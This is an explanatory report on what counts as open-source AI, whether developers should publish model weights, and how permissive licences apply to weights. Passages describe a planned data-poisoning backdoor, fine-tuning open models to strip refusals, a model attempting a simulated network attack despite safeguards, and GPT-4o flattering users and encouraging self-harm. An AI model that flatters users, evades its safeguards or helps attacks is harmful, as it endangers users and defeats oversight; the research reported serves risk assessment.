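The security expert Bruce Schneier called the OSI's Open Source AI Definition "terrible" in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*. In his view, training data is a neural network's source code because it is how the model gets programmed. Bradley Kühn (2024) complained in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”* that the public cannot reproduce a system without its training set. He blamed the OSI's view that a definition is pointless if no existing system can meet it.

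That explanation doesn't quite fit the OSI's own trial. All five models that passed had publicly available training sets, so they would already have met a rule requiring public data. Several of the OSI's critics want a stronger rule requiring freely licensed data, which would have been much harder to meet. The data for OLMo and T5, for example, came largely from web pages whose authors had never granted a free licence.

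#### The Free Software Foundation

The Free Software Foundation's *Free Software Supporter* (November 2024) took the preliminary position that a machine-learning application is free only if its software is free and its training data and related scripts respect the four freedoms. In *Free Software Foundation's criteria for free machine learning applications* (February 2025), Kooyman and Siewicz, two of the Foundation's officials, added that users need to be able to retrain a model from scratch as well as continue its training. They described the criteria as a work in progress with no deadline.

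The Foundation was still asking for training data in March 2026. According to Slashdot's *FSF Threatens Anthropic Over Infringed Copyright*, Anthropic's training data apparently included a book whose copyright the Foundation holds, and the Foundation urged the company to share complete training inputs with every user.

The Foundation would call an application that withholds private medical data nonfree. FOSS Force (2025) reported that it would still consider using the application ethical if the software is free and users receive the application in a form that supports further training, retraining from scratch or both.

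#### The Software Freedom Conservancy

The Software Freedom Conservancy, a US non-profit that supports free software projects, convened a committee on AI programming assistants in 2022. The Conservancy's *SFC Announces Aspirational Statement on LLM-backed generative AI for Programming* (2024) describes the committee's ideal assistant. Its developers would identify all the training data and make it publicly available under a free licence. People would use the assistant only to write free software, a limit that would violate criterion 6 of the OSD if a licence imposed it.

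The committee said it did not intend the statement as a definition. Kühn, who writes for the Conservancy, was also unsure whether freely licensed data was the only way to respect users' rights, and expected a good answer to take at least a decade. He wanted the OSI to reissue the OSAID as recommendations.

#### Debian

Debian is a volunteer project that produces a free operating system, and the OSI based the OSD on Debian's guidelines. Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) contains a proposal by the developer Mo Zhou to treat models released without their original training data or program as failing those guidelines. The proposal would have kept such models out of "main", the section of Debian's archive reserved for free software. Eight developers seconded it. In background notes that Debian published, Zhou accepts that some of the models the proposal would exclude might satisfy the OSAID.

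Zhou withdrew the proposal in May 2025, before any vote, so Debian did not adopt the position. In lumin's *withdrawing Proposal A* (2025), posted under Zhou's username, he said that the community was underprepared and that someone first needed to search the archive for packages the rule would affect. Debian's *General Resolution* (2026), on which developers voted in August, concerned a different question, the use of language models in Debian.

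Zhou's withdrawal message also contains a practical argument for requiring the data. He planned to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, in a small neural network, using only a Raspberry Pi and materials already in Debian. He would then ask how anyone could repair the model by editing its numbers. Someone with the training data might find the poisoned examples, delete them and retrain. This is realistic for a small model in a Debian package, but for a large language model it would mean searching trillions of words and paying for another training run. The data would therefore mainly help organisations with a lot of computing power.

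#### What the disagreement turns on

The OSI and the Free Software Foundation disagree partly about labels. Both accept that a hospital may have good reason to keep patient data private. If the hospital described the data well enough and published everything else, the OSI would call the model open source and the Foundation would call it nonfree. The Foundation's approach gives developers a stronger reason to look for data they can share. Developers who can't share their data have a reason to publish the rest under the OSI's approach.

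The other part is how good a model trained only on shareable data can be. In June 2025, the research group EleutherAI and its partners released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text, and trained two models with 7 billion parameters on it. The models performed about as well as Meta's Llama models of the same size from 2023. The OSI was therefore right that a strict data rule would reduce performance, at least for large general-purpose models. The reduction is likely to be smaller for narrow tasks that need less data.

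### Grading a release by its parts

ITPro's *New definition of open source AI is "flawed", experts say* reports that Peter Zaitsev, founder of the database company Percona, criticised the OSI for a "one size fits all" approach and wanted a spectrum instead. The Model Openness Framework provides a spectrum by sorting releases into three classes, according to which of its 17 components the developer has published under open licences.

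| Class | What the developer publishes |
|---|---|
| III: Open Model | Architecture, final weights, technical report, evaluation results, model card and data card (a summary of the training data) |
| II: Open Tooling | Everything in Class III, plus code for training, inference and evaluation, and the evaluation data |
| I: Open Science | Everything in Class II, plus the training datasets, the code that prepared them, intermediate checkpoints and a research paper |

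The OSAID falls between Classes II and I. It requires the code that prepared the data, but not every dataset. It requires less documentation, since evaluation results are optional.

In *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026) recommend the framework as the reference standard for assessing how open AI systems are when they seek recognition as digital public goods. This status is for open technologies that support the UN's development goals. According to the report's foreword, no AI system had yet gained it under the existing standard.

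A graded scheme gives partial releases credit for what they contain. But it lets a company advertise an "Open Model" without publishing any training code, which will mislead readers who don't know that this is the name of the lowest class.

Developers can use the framework as a list of separate decisions. Documentation and inference code help people run the model and rarely create legal problems. The developer normally owns its training code too, so the main drawback of publishing it is that competitors can learn from it. Intermediate checkpoints take a lot of storage but are valuable to researchers.

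Publishing the datasets carries the greatest legal risk. Sharing a dataset means copying it again, which a copyright exception for training may not cover. A developer can instead publish the filtering code and a full list of sources, which could satisfy the OSAID but not the Free Software Foundation. It is best to decide what to publish before collecting the data, because it is difficult to work out later where billions of documents came from.

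### What people can do with the weights alone

How much the missing parts matter depends on what a recipient wants to do. Suppose a developer publishes only the weights and inference code, both under Apache-2.0.

The freedom to use the model is then almost complete. Anyone with suitable hardware can run it for any purpose, without sending data to the developer or depending on the developer to keep a service going. People are similarly free to share the original or their own version, but they can't pass on the data or training code, which they never received.

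People are only partly free to modify the model. They can fine-tune, merge or compress it, which is enough for most purposes. But anyone who wants a version that was never trained on a certain publisher's books has to train a new model. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus writes in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight* that people can adapt an open-weight model but can't rebuild it or investigate it as they like. He contrasts such models with Olmo and Nvidia's Nemotron, whose developers also publish data and training recipes.

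Withholding the training data limits the freedom to study a model more than it limits the other freedoms. Researchers can test an open-weight model's behaviour. They can also examine its internal calculations, which they can't do with a model available only through a company's service. But without the training data, they can't trace an answer to the documents that produced it, or check whether the model was trained on the questions in a test.

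People who have only a model's finished weights also can't do research like the Olmo memorisation study that the Open Source Initiative cites, which depended on the full dataset and the checkpoints. With the finished weights alone, the researchers could have fine-tuned the model on new facts, but that would have shown how a finished model learns information, not how a model learns it during its original training. They also couldn't have searched the original data to confirm that the facts were new to the model.

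This example supports the critics of the OSAID more than the Open Source Initiative (OSI) acknowledges. The OSI classes intermediate checkpoints as "nice to have", and the OSAID permits gaps in the data. A model could therefore meet the definition and still be unsuitable for this experiment. The OSI's position is stronger on modification, because most people who modify a model start from the finished weights.

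### How actual releases compare

The table applies these tests to three releases. Only Olmo 3 comes with a full record of its training. The other two have different licences. Metavert's *Open Source AI vs Open-Weight Models* lists DeepSeek's models under the MIT licence and Meta's Llama 4 under a custom licence with branding requirements.

| | Olmo 3 (November 2025) | DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | Llama 4 (April 2025) |
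|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Published, with intermediate checkpoints | Published | Published to people who accept the licence |
| Terms on the weights | Apache-2.0 | MIT | Meta's own, with restrictions |
| Inference code | Published | Published | Published |
| Complete training code | Published | Not published | Not published |
| Training data | Published | General description only | General description only |
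| Freedom to use | Yes | Yes | Limited by the licence |
| Freedom to study | Yes | In part | In part |
| Freedom to modify | Yes | In part | In part, and limited by the licence |
| Freedom to share | Yes | Yes | Limited by the licence |
| Model Openness Framework | Probably Class I | Class III at most | None, because the licence is not open |
| Meets the OSAID | Probably | No | No |

DeepSeek could meet the OSAID without changing its licence by publishing its training code and a full account of its data. Meta would have to do the same and also replace its licence. Even Olmo 3 would probably fail the Free Software Foundation's test, because much of its data comes from the web and Ai2 can't license other people's pages.

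Olmo is unusual, but it isn't the only model of its kind. Swiss public institutions released Apertus in September 2025, also under Apache-2.0. According to Mozilla, the consortium behind Apertus trained it on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code.

Such releases are rare among the models that attract the most attention, and Mozilla's comparison of sixteen models included none. Its note on the missing "data recipe" lists the ten criteria of the Open Source Definition (OSD), none of which mentions training data. The requirement for a data recipe comes from the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID).

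Licences alone can't explain Mozilla's result. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) points out in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report have an OSI-approved licence, but that this does not mean they meet the OSAID. The OSI still takes it as a sign that developers want to meet the community's expectations. Using an approved licence is also the easiest way to appear open, since a developer can add a licence file in minutes without revealing anything about how it trained the model.

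Many companies go further and call such models open source. The European Open Source AI Index, which treats openness as a matter of degree, gives Llama as an example of a model marketed as open source and finds OLMo much more open. As Kühn notes, the OSI can't prevent Meta from using the term because it failed to trademark "open source" in its early days.

People choosing a model need to check which files the developer has published, rather than rely on the label or the name of the licence. A developer can make this easier by calling a release like DeepSeek-V3.2 "an open-weight model under the MIT licence" and listing the parts it has withheld. The EU's AI Act has its own test of openness, so neither that description nor meeting the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) determines whether a model qualifies for the Act's exemptions.

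## Deciding whether to publish the weights at all: misuse and the limits of the software analogy

A developer can't take back model weights once people have downloaded them. It can repair most other mistakes in a release, for example by adding the training code a year later, correcting the documentation or putting the next version under a different licence. It therefore has to decide whether to publish the weights before it chooses the terms, and experience with open source software is only a partial guide to that decision.

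### What happens when a developer wants a model back

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the previous one. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025. People were downloading that model from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If it had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a better version, but nobody would have had to switch.

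Hosting sites can delete a model. This deters many casual users, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026), an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, but determined people can still find a copy stored or uploaded elsewhere. The Apache-2.0 licence that covers gpt-oss is also perpetual, so OpenAI can't withdraw its permission from people who keep to the terms.

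Published source code is just as hard to recall, and old versions of popular programs circulate for decades. Developers have mostly been able to live with this because of how people find and fix flaws in software.

### Where the comparison with software security breaks down

Eric Raymond's *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1999) makes the best-known argument for developing software in the open: "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Anyone can read the code, spot a mistake and propose a correction, which the project sends to its users. The table shows how much of this applies to weights. Its last column covers a closed model, which people can use only through the developer's service.

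| | Open source software | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can fix a flaw | Anyone who can program | Anyone who can afford to train the model further, though the flaw may return | Only the developer |
| When a fix reaches users | When they install the update | When they download new weights | At once |
| Whether inspection reveals flaws | Often, because people can read the code | Sometimes, through testing and study of the model's internal calculations | Sometimes, but outsiders can only test its answers |
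| Whether the publisher can monitor use | No | No | Yes |
| What a malicious user gains | Usually a tool for one kind of job | A general-purpose tool without working safeguards | A general-purpose tool with safeguards, and the risk of a ban |

The row on fixes doesn't show who is harmed by a flaw, which affects whether people install the fix. A security hole in a web server endangers the person who runs the server, so they have good reason to install it. The same is true of some model flaws. If a model obeys instructions hidden in a web page, the person running it is the likely victim and will want the new weights. But if the flaw is that the model helps people plan cyberattacks, someone with the old copy may want to keep it for that reason.

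Software updates have their own weakness, because a published fix also shows attackers where the hole was. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from the research organisation Epoch AI, includes an October 2026 experiment on the Firefox browser. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Open-source projects may therefore have less time than before to distribute their fixes.

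Inspection is useful for models too. DeepSeek's publication of its R1 model let independent researchers study the safety of a system close to the best available. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, wide access makes it more likely, though not certain, that someone will discover a harmful flaw. But since a model has no faulty line of code to correct, researchers who find a fault often know only that certain inputs lead to bad outputs. They may not be able to tell which other inputs would do the same.

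Software publishers have never been able to monitor how people use their programs, and the Free Software Foundation would regard any attempt to control that use as a violation of freedom 0. A company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers, however, can check who its customers are, look for signs of misuse and close accounts. Chae and colleagues point out that developers of open-weight models often have no practical way to detect misuse or respond to it.

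Developers guard against misuse mainly by filtering a model's inputs and outputs and by training the model to refuse harmful requests. People who have the weights can run the model without the filters and can undo the refusals with a modest amount of further training. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. A licence that forbids such uses is unlikely to deter people who are willing to commit a serious crime.

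The freedom to modify a program has always included the freedom to remove its safety checks. Open source developers accepted this because most programs could do only limited harm when misused. Whether the same freedom is acceptable for a particular model depends on what people could do with the model once its safeguards are removed, and on what they could do without the model.

### Marginal risk, and how OpenAI estimated it

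The marginal risk of a release is the expected harm if the developer publishes the model minus the expected harm if it doesn't. The second quantity is rarely zero, because a malicious person can already download other models, try to trick closed ones or read a textbook. A dangerous model can therefore have a low marginal risk if equally dangerous models are already available.

OpenAI made an estimate of this kind before it published gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions. Could an attacker fine-tune the larger model to reach the company's "High" capability level in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity? Would releasing it significantly advance what open models could do in biology? In biology, "High" means a model gives novices meaningful help in creating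 known biological threats.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) played the part of an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could train gpt-oss further but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They produced a version that almost never refused a request, and found that it had lost none of its general ability. They also trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity. For comparison, they tested three open-weight models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's own closed model o3, which the company had placed below "High".

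In biology, the modified gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's benchmarks and below it on the others. It generally outscored the other open models. In separate tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1. It did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. In cybersecurity, the extra training barely helped, and no version beat o3. None of the models completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints from the researchers.

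The marginal risk depends on what an attacker could already do in August 2025. Someone who wanted help with biology could already download DeepSeek R1 or try to get past the safeguards on o3. Releasing gpt-oss would give them a model a few points better than DeepSeek R1 and about as good as o3. Someone who wanted help with a cyberattack gained nothing if they could already get past o3's safeguards. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach "High" even after fine-tuning, and the company published it.

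That estimate depends on what an attacker could have got out of o3. The researchers compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that doesn't refuse biology requests, which they treated as an upper limit on what someone could extract from the public version. If the public version's safeguards worked well, attackers could get less from it, and gpt-oss gave them more than the comparison suggests. The estimate could also be too high, because OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model, and the rival open models could probably have done better if they had been fine-tuned too. The researchers also acknowledge that most of their tests were harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks, and that a real attacker might have better data and tools.

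A more basic difficulty is that small additions accumulate. Suppose ten developers, one after another, each publish a model that scores three points higher than the best open model on a test of dangerous knowledge. Each can truthfully say that its release added little, yet the best open model's score has risen by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well, which in practice means setting a capability level above which they won't publish the weights, whatever their competitors have done.

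Casper and colleagues knew of no leading open-weight model, other than OpenAI's, whose developer had reported deliberately fine-tuning it for harm before release. Most technical reports describe only how the model behaves with its safeguards intact, so readers learn little about what people can do with downloaded weights.

### Whether a developer can leave the danger out

If people can remove a model's refusals, a developer might instead try to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by training several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. One model learned from the full dataset, while others learned from data with documents related to biological threats removed. An automatic filter flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list. In the strictest version, the researchers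 discarded everything it flagged, between 8 and 9 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. In a milder version, a second program reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training.

The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on questions about biological threats, and about as well on everything else the researchers measured. They still resisted learning about these threats when the team trained them further on text about the subject, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Safeguards that developers add after the main training had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

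The protection had clear limits:

- It didn't work when the researchers put the relevant information in front of the model, as a web search tool would. Another technique helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood further training and supplied information together.
- Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge and not for general tendencies. Other teams that filtered out toxic text did not get models that reliably resisted producing it.
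- The models were small and weaker than others of their size, so the result may not hold for leading models.
- 10,000 steps is not a large amount of training. The researchers' attacks took about 17 hours on two powerful chips. They think a shortage of good data would hinder an attacker more, since it had cost over $200,000 to create the datasets and tests they used.

OpenAI had less success with weaker filtering. The company roughly halved the amount of some biological data in gpt-oss's training, but the model did as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model trained without that reduction. A model may be able to learn the material from only part of it. Filtering is even harder for cybersecurity, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate defensive knowledge from offensive knowledge.

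A developer that wants to use filtering has to plan the release before training starts, and one that builds on somebody else's weights can't use it. Filtering is compatible with the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID), which requires developers to release the filtering code but not the discarded documents. O'Brien and colleagues published their code and models and kept the discarded documents private.

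### How far open models trail closed ones

The marginal risk of a release depends partly on the lag between open and closed models, and estimates of that lag vary. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Mozilla estimated about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found that it lagged by about eight months, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

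Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones depend partly on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. The private results may be more accurate, because developers can prepare their models for public tests, deliberately or not.

For misuse, the lag in particular skills matters more than the average lag. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that GLM-5.2, a Z.ai model from June, matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short cybersecurity tasks. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a model from nearly seven months earlier. In 2025 the institute had measured lags of 6 to 10 months. Epoch AI's cybersecurity index put GLM-5.2's successor,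 GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind in October 2026, so it isn't clear that the lag is still shrinking.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot launched on 16 July 2026, shows how uneven the lag can be. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the best American models at building web interfaces, and that Moonshot planned to publish the weights on 27 July. A week after the launch, the British and American institutes published a joint cybersecurity test. On average, Kimi K3 got to step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models and 11 for GLM-5.2 (CAISI, 2026). Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and it completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, but the result suggests that Kimi K3 could attack a small, poorly protected company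 without human help once it had initial access.

If the lag stays this short, capabilities now limited to closed models will probably be downloadable within a year. The UK institute regards the interval as time for defenders to prepare. It also warns that its results don't show whether open models will soon match the unusually large jump in cyber capability made by two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, in April 2026.

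### The debate in 2026

Kimi K3 set off a public argument in the US about whether companies should publish the weights of such models. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban and decided against it. Many companies, including Microsoft, publicly supported open weights.

Their main argument is about competition. The Open Source Initiative agrees with them that open weights widen access to advanced AI and keep the market competitive. It describes users of closed models as "locked into one provider, using their infrastructure and paying their fees". Price is a large part of the argument. In the UK institute's simulated attack, a full run cost about $85 with the closed models and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Demand has grown quickly. Gillin (2026), in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, reports that open-weight models' share of traffic through the software company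 Vercel's AI gateway rose from 7 per cent in December 2025 to 56 per cent in August 2026.

Supporters also want people to be able to run models without depending on anyone. Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, cites a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal. "None of them could have rented this," he writes. Running a model locally also protects private data and prevents the developer from altering the model later. Open weights help researchers too, and the UK institute uses them in some of its safety research.

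Another argument for publishing weights is that a hospital or a volunteer software project can use an open model to look for security holes in its own systems, without sending its code to another company or waiting for that company's approval. In July 2026 Nvidia announced an industry group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, which the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists among its sources.

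Critics mostly accept these benefits but object that nobody can reverse a release, while models become more dangerous as they improve. The UK institute writes that publishing the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities "creates a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* rejects a simple choice between open and closed, but argues that neither current regulation nor current safeguards can contain the risks from advanced models once they are public. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI wrote in 2025 that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach the "High" level.

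Supporters and critics of publishing weights are often talking about different models. A speech model for Māori or a plant-disease detector poses no serious danger, and neither do most of the models that companies use to answer customers' questions. Critics are concerned about the few most capable models at any time. For those, the supporters' arguments about privacy and language are weaker, because a slightly older model would usually be good enough. The arguments about competition and defence still apply, since a company or a defender with last year's model is at a disadvantage.

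For the most capable models, the decision to publish the weights depends largely on whether attackers or defenders would gain more. Defenders can search their own code for holes, and they also have legitimate access to closed models. But they have to find the holes, fix them and get users to install the fixes, while an attacker needs only one unpatched hole. The Firefox experiment suggests that attackers have the advantage at least in the days between a fix's publication and its installation. The balance could change over a longer period, but there is little evidence on this yet.

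Supporters can also reply that one company's restraint achieves little. Eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, were open-weight in August 2026, and seven of those eight were Chinese. An American company that withholds a model of similar ability doesn't prevent anyone from getting one. This argument is good only if the company's model is no better than those already available, because releasing a better one would change what attackers can do.

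### The practical options

A developer doesn't have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

| Option | What speaks for it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | Gives users and researchers all the benefits of open weights | The developer can't reverse it |
| Staged release | Reveals problems while the developer can still stop | Delays the benefits, and early stages may not reveal what people would do with the weights |
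| Access for vetted users | Allows serious research and defensive work | Excludes most people, and one leak has the same effect as a full release |
| No release | Lets the developer monitor use, correct faults and withdraw the model | Users depend on the developer and have to trust it with their data |

Full release suits a model that stays well below dangerous levels of capability even after determined fine-tuning. For a small or narrow-purpose model, the developer can often establish this quickly by comparing it with stronger models that are already public. For a model that would be the most capable open one in biology or cybersecurity, the developer needs tests like OpenAI's. It is better if outsiders run some of them, because a company that has already spent money on a launch has a reason to prefer reassuring results.

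In a staged release, the developer gives access to progressively larger groups. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, when it published four versions of increasing size between February and November. Today a developer would more likely start with a hosted service, then let customers fine-tune the model on its servers, and publish the weights last. The fine-tuning stage is the most informative, because it shows how people would modify the model while the developer can still watch and intervene. Casper and colleagues also discuss technical ways to release a model partially, such as keeping part of it on the developer's server or making it run only on particular hardware, but these are slow, costly or untested at scale.

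Vetted access works best when users run the model on the developer's servers. If they receive the weights instead, vetting works only as long as none of them shares the weights. In February 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model to researchers who applied for it, and within about a week someone had posted the weights publicly. A contract with the approved users doesn't bind people who download a leaked copy. A model limited to approved users also isn't open source, because the Open Source Definition forbids discrimination against persons or groups.

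Keeping the weights private doesn't remove the risk of misuse. People can still trick a closed model into helping with harmful tasks, and a thief who obtained the weights could remove the safeguards as easily as someone who downloaded an open model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no publicly confirmed case of such a theft as of December 2025, but says many companies' security may not withstand the most capable attackers. A developer that withholds a model because it is dangerous therefore also has to pay to protect the weights.

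When the test results are unclear, it makes sense to start with hosted access. The developer can publish the weights later if the model proves safe enough, or once comparable weights are available anyway. If it publishes first and then finds a problem, it can no longer switch to another option.

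## Choosing a permissive licence

A developer who publishes a model's weights also has to decide what people may do with them. Permissive licences have the simplest terms. The usual choices are MIT, from the 1980s, and Apache-2.0, from 2004, both written for software.

Newer licences are meant specifically for models. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that supports open source projects, launched OpenMDW in 2025 and released version 1.1 on 28 May 2026. The ModelGo licences come from a research project in Singapore. Duan (2026) submitted the two permissive ones to the OSI for approval and describes their terms. The table compares the licences as they stood in August 2026.

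| | MIT | Apache-2.0 | OpenMDW-1.1 | ModelGo Zero and Attribution 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material it covers | Software and its documentation | A work of authorship, in source or object form | Models and related data, documentation and software | A model and "Complementary Materials" |
| Rights it grants | Use, copy, modify, distribute, sublicense, sell | Copyright and patent rights | Copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights | Copyright and patent rights |
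| Notice duties | Keep the copyright notice and licence text | Include the licence, keep notices and NOTICE contents, mark changed files | Keep the licence text and applicable notices | Zero: no attribution or statement of changes on derivatives. Attribution: licence, attribution and statement of changes |
| Patent terms | None | A detailed licence from each contributor | Part of the general grant | Part of the grant |
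| Outputs | No mention | No mention | No restrictions | Mentioned only to limit liability |
| What ends it | No termination clause | A patent suit over the work ends the patent licence only | A patent or copyright suit over the materials ends everything, unless it answers an earlier suit | Check the final text, which was still under review |

### Where software wording fits weights badly

The MIT licence gives permission to deal in "this software and associated documentation files". Weights are numbers that a program loads, so it is debatable whether they are software. The doubt is mostly theoretical, because if a developer publishes a folder that contains only weights and the MIT licence, a court is unlikely to accept a later argument that the licence covered nothing. A developer can remove the doubt by stating in the documentation that the licence covers the weights. When DeepSeek released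 R1 in January 2025, it stated that the MIT licence covered the weights and that people could use the model for distillation.

The MIT licence doesn't mention patents, which is a more practical gap. Some lawyers argue that permission to use a program implies permission under the author's patents, but a company that wants certainty needs an express patent licence, such as the one in Apache-2.0.

The first difficulty with applying Apache-2.0 to weights is deciding whether they are source form or object form. Under the GPL, the answer may determine whether a distributor must supply training data. It matters much less under Apache-2.0, which allows distribution in either form, and it mainly affects credit. Apache-2.0 requires copyright and attribution notices to be retained only in the source form of a derivative work. If weights are object form, someone who publishes a fine-tuned version must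 therefore include the licence and the contents of any NOTICE file but may drop the other notices.

The duty to mark changed files fits model weights even less well. A programmer who edits a source file can add a comment at the top, but a weights file has no such place for a note. Fine-tuning often changes numbers throughout the file, so a note that the file has changed conveys very little. After a merge, it isn't obvious which of the original files counts as modified. Some fine-tuning methods leave the original file alone and store the adjustments in a small separate file, so there may be nothing to mark. It is sensible to name the original model and describe the changes in the model card, which achieves the purpose of the rule but may not satisfy its exact wording.

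Apache-2.0 defines both the licensed work and derivative works as works of authorship, which model weights may not be. Its patent licence relies on the same definitions and covers only patents that a contribution necessarily infringes, alone or in combination with the work. If a developer publishes only weights, and a patented method runs in inference code from another source, users can't be sure that the patent licence applies.

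None of this has stopped companies from using Apache-licensed models, and it probably shouldn't. A developer who chose the licence plainly meant to let people use the weights, and few would sue over a missing change notice. Duan separately objects that software licences don't define models, outputs or distilled models, which leaves some activities outside the owner's control. But a developer who wants permissive terms has little need for that control. In December 2025 Duan removed distilled models from ModelGo's definition of derivative materials, so ModelGo now differs little from Apache-2.0 on this point.

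### OpenMDW-1.1 clause by clause

The Linux Foundation wrote OpenMDW, a licence of nine short paragraphs, partly for academics. Dolan (2026) says in *For Approval* that researchers who wanted to follow the Model Openness Framework found it complicated to match licences to the parts of a release, and asked for a single licence that covered everything.

**Acceptance.** People accept the agreement by exercising the rights it grants, which is an attempt to make the licence a contract as well as a copyright permission. But if nobody owns any rights in the weights, a person who runs them may not be exercising a right the licence granted, and it is unclear whether they have agreed to anything. A participant in the OSI's review suggested that a licence might be enforceable without copyright, an idea Colagioia (2026) found worrying.

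The agreement covers "Model Materials", meaning one or more models, including architecture and parameters, and all related data, documentation and software that the provider supplies under it. It doesn't distinguish between source and object form. It also doesn't require the provider to publish more, since files that the provider keeps back are not Model Materials. A release under this licence can therefore fall far short of the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID).

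OpenMDW's grant lets people "deal in the Model Materials without restriction" under all copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights in them. The phrase "deal in" comes from the MIT licence. The database right is useful when a European developer includes a dataset, but the trade secret right adds little because publication ends secrecy. The patent wording is broad and vague. Apache-2.0 specifies which patents each contributor licenses, while OpenMDW refers only to rights "included or embodied" in the materials. Dolan acknowledged that "all" covers only rights that the provider holds or can pass on.

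Anyone who distributes any part of the materials must keep a copy of the agreement and the copyright and origin notices that apply to that part. The agreement does not require distributors to include a NOTICE file or mark changes.

OpenMDW-1.1 imposes no restrictions or obligations on the use of a model's outputs, so people may use them to train a competing model. The US company Arcee AI moved its Trinity models to this licence, and its *Trinity Large Thinking* lists distillation among the permitted uses. The clause doesn't guarantee that an output is free of other people's rights. MIT and Apache-2.0 don't mention outputs, which probably has the same effect, but an express statement is useful now that many companies' terms restrict how outputs can be used.

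Mentioning a model's outputs in only one part of a licence can be worse than not mentioning them at all. Pamela Chestek, a Californian lawyer who takes part in OSI reviews, raised this concern about ModelGo, which mentions outputs only when limiting the licensor's liability. In comments that Duan reproduces, she asked whether the mention might imply that the licence did not grant the rights needed to create outputs. Duan preferred to keep it because AI agents now write code and run it automatically, which makes liability for outputs a real risk.

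The provider gives no warranty and accepts no liability, as in most open source licences. Another paragraph makes the user "solely responsible" for clearing other people's rights in the materials, obtaining any consents and investigating what the materials contain. If that paragraph creates a duty, a user who never checked the training data could lose the licence, because the grant depends on "compliance with this agreement".

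Dolan argued that the paragraph only assigns risk, and pointed to similar words in Apache-2.0, which makes users solely responsible for deciding whether their use is appropriate. Chestek answered that a court could still read it as imposing a duty, and cited a standard manual on contract drafting. Dolan's reading is more natural, since no permissive licence requires every user to research a model's origins. But he accepted that the drafting criticism was probably fair and offered to explain the intended meaning in the licence's FAQ. Dolan notes that released models keep the licence text they shipped with, so a corrected version wouldn't help people who already have a model.

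### Ending a licence because of a lawsuit

The remaining clause, which caused most of the problems, ends all of a person's rights under the licence if they file, maintain or voluntarily join a lawsuit claiming that the Model Materials "directly or indirectly infringe any patent or copyright". The only exception is a lawsuit that responds to a corresponding one against that person. In OpenMDW-1.0 the clause covered only patents, and the addition of copyright is the only substantive change in version 1.1.

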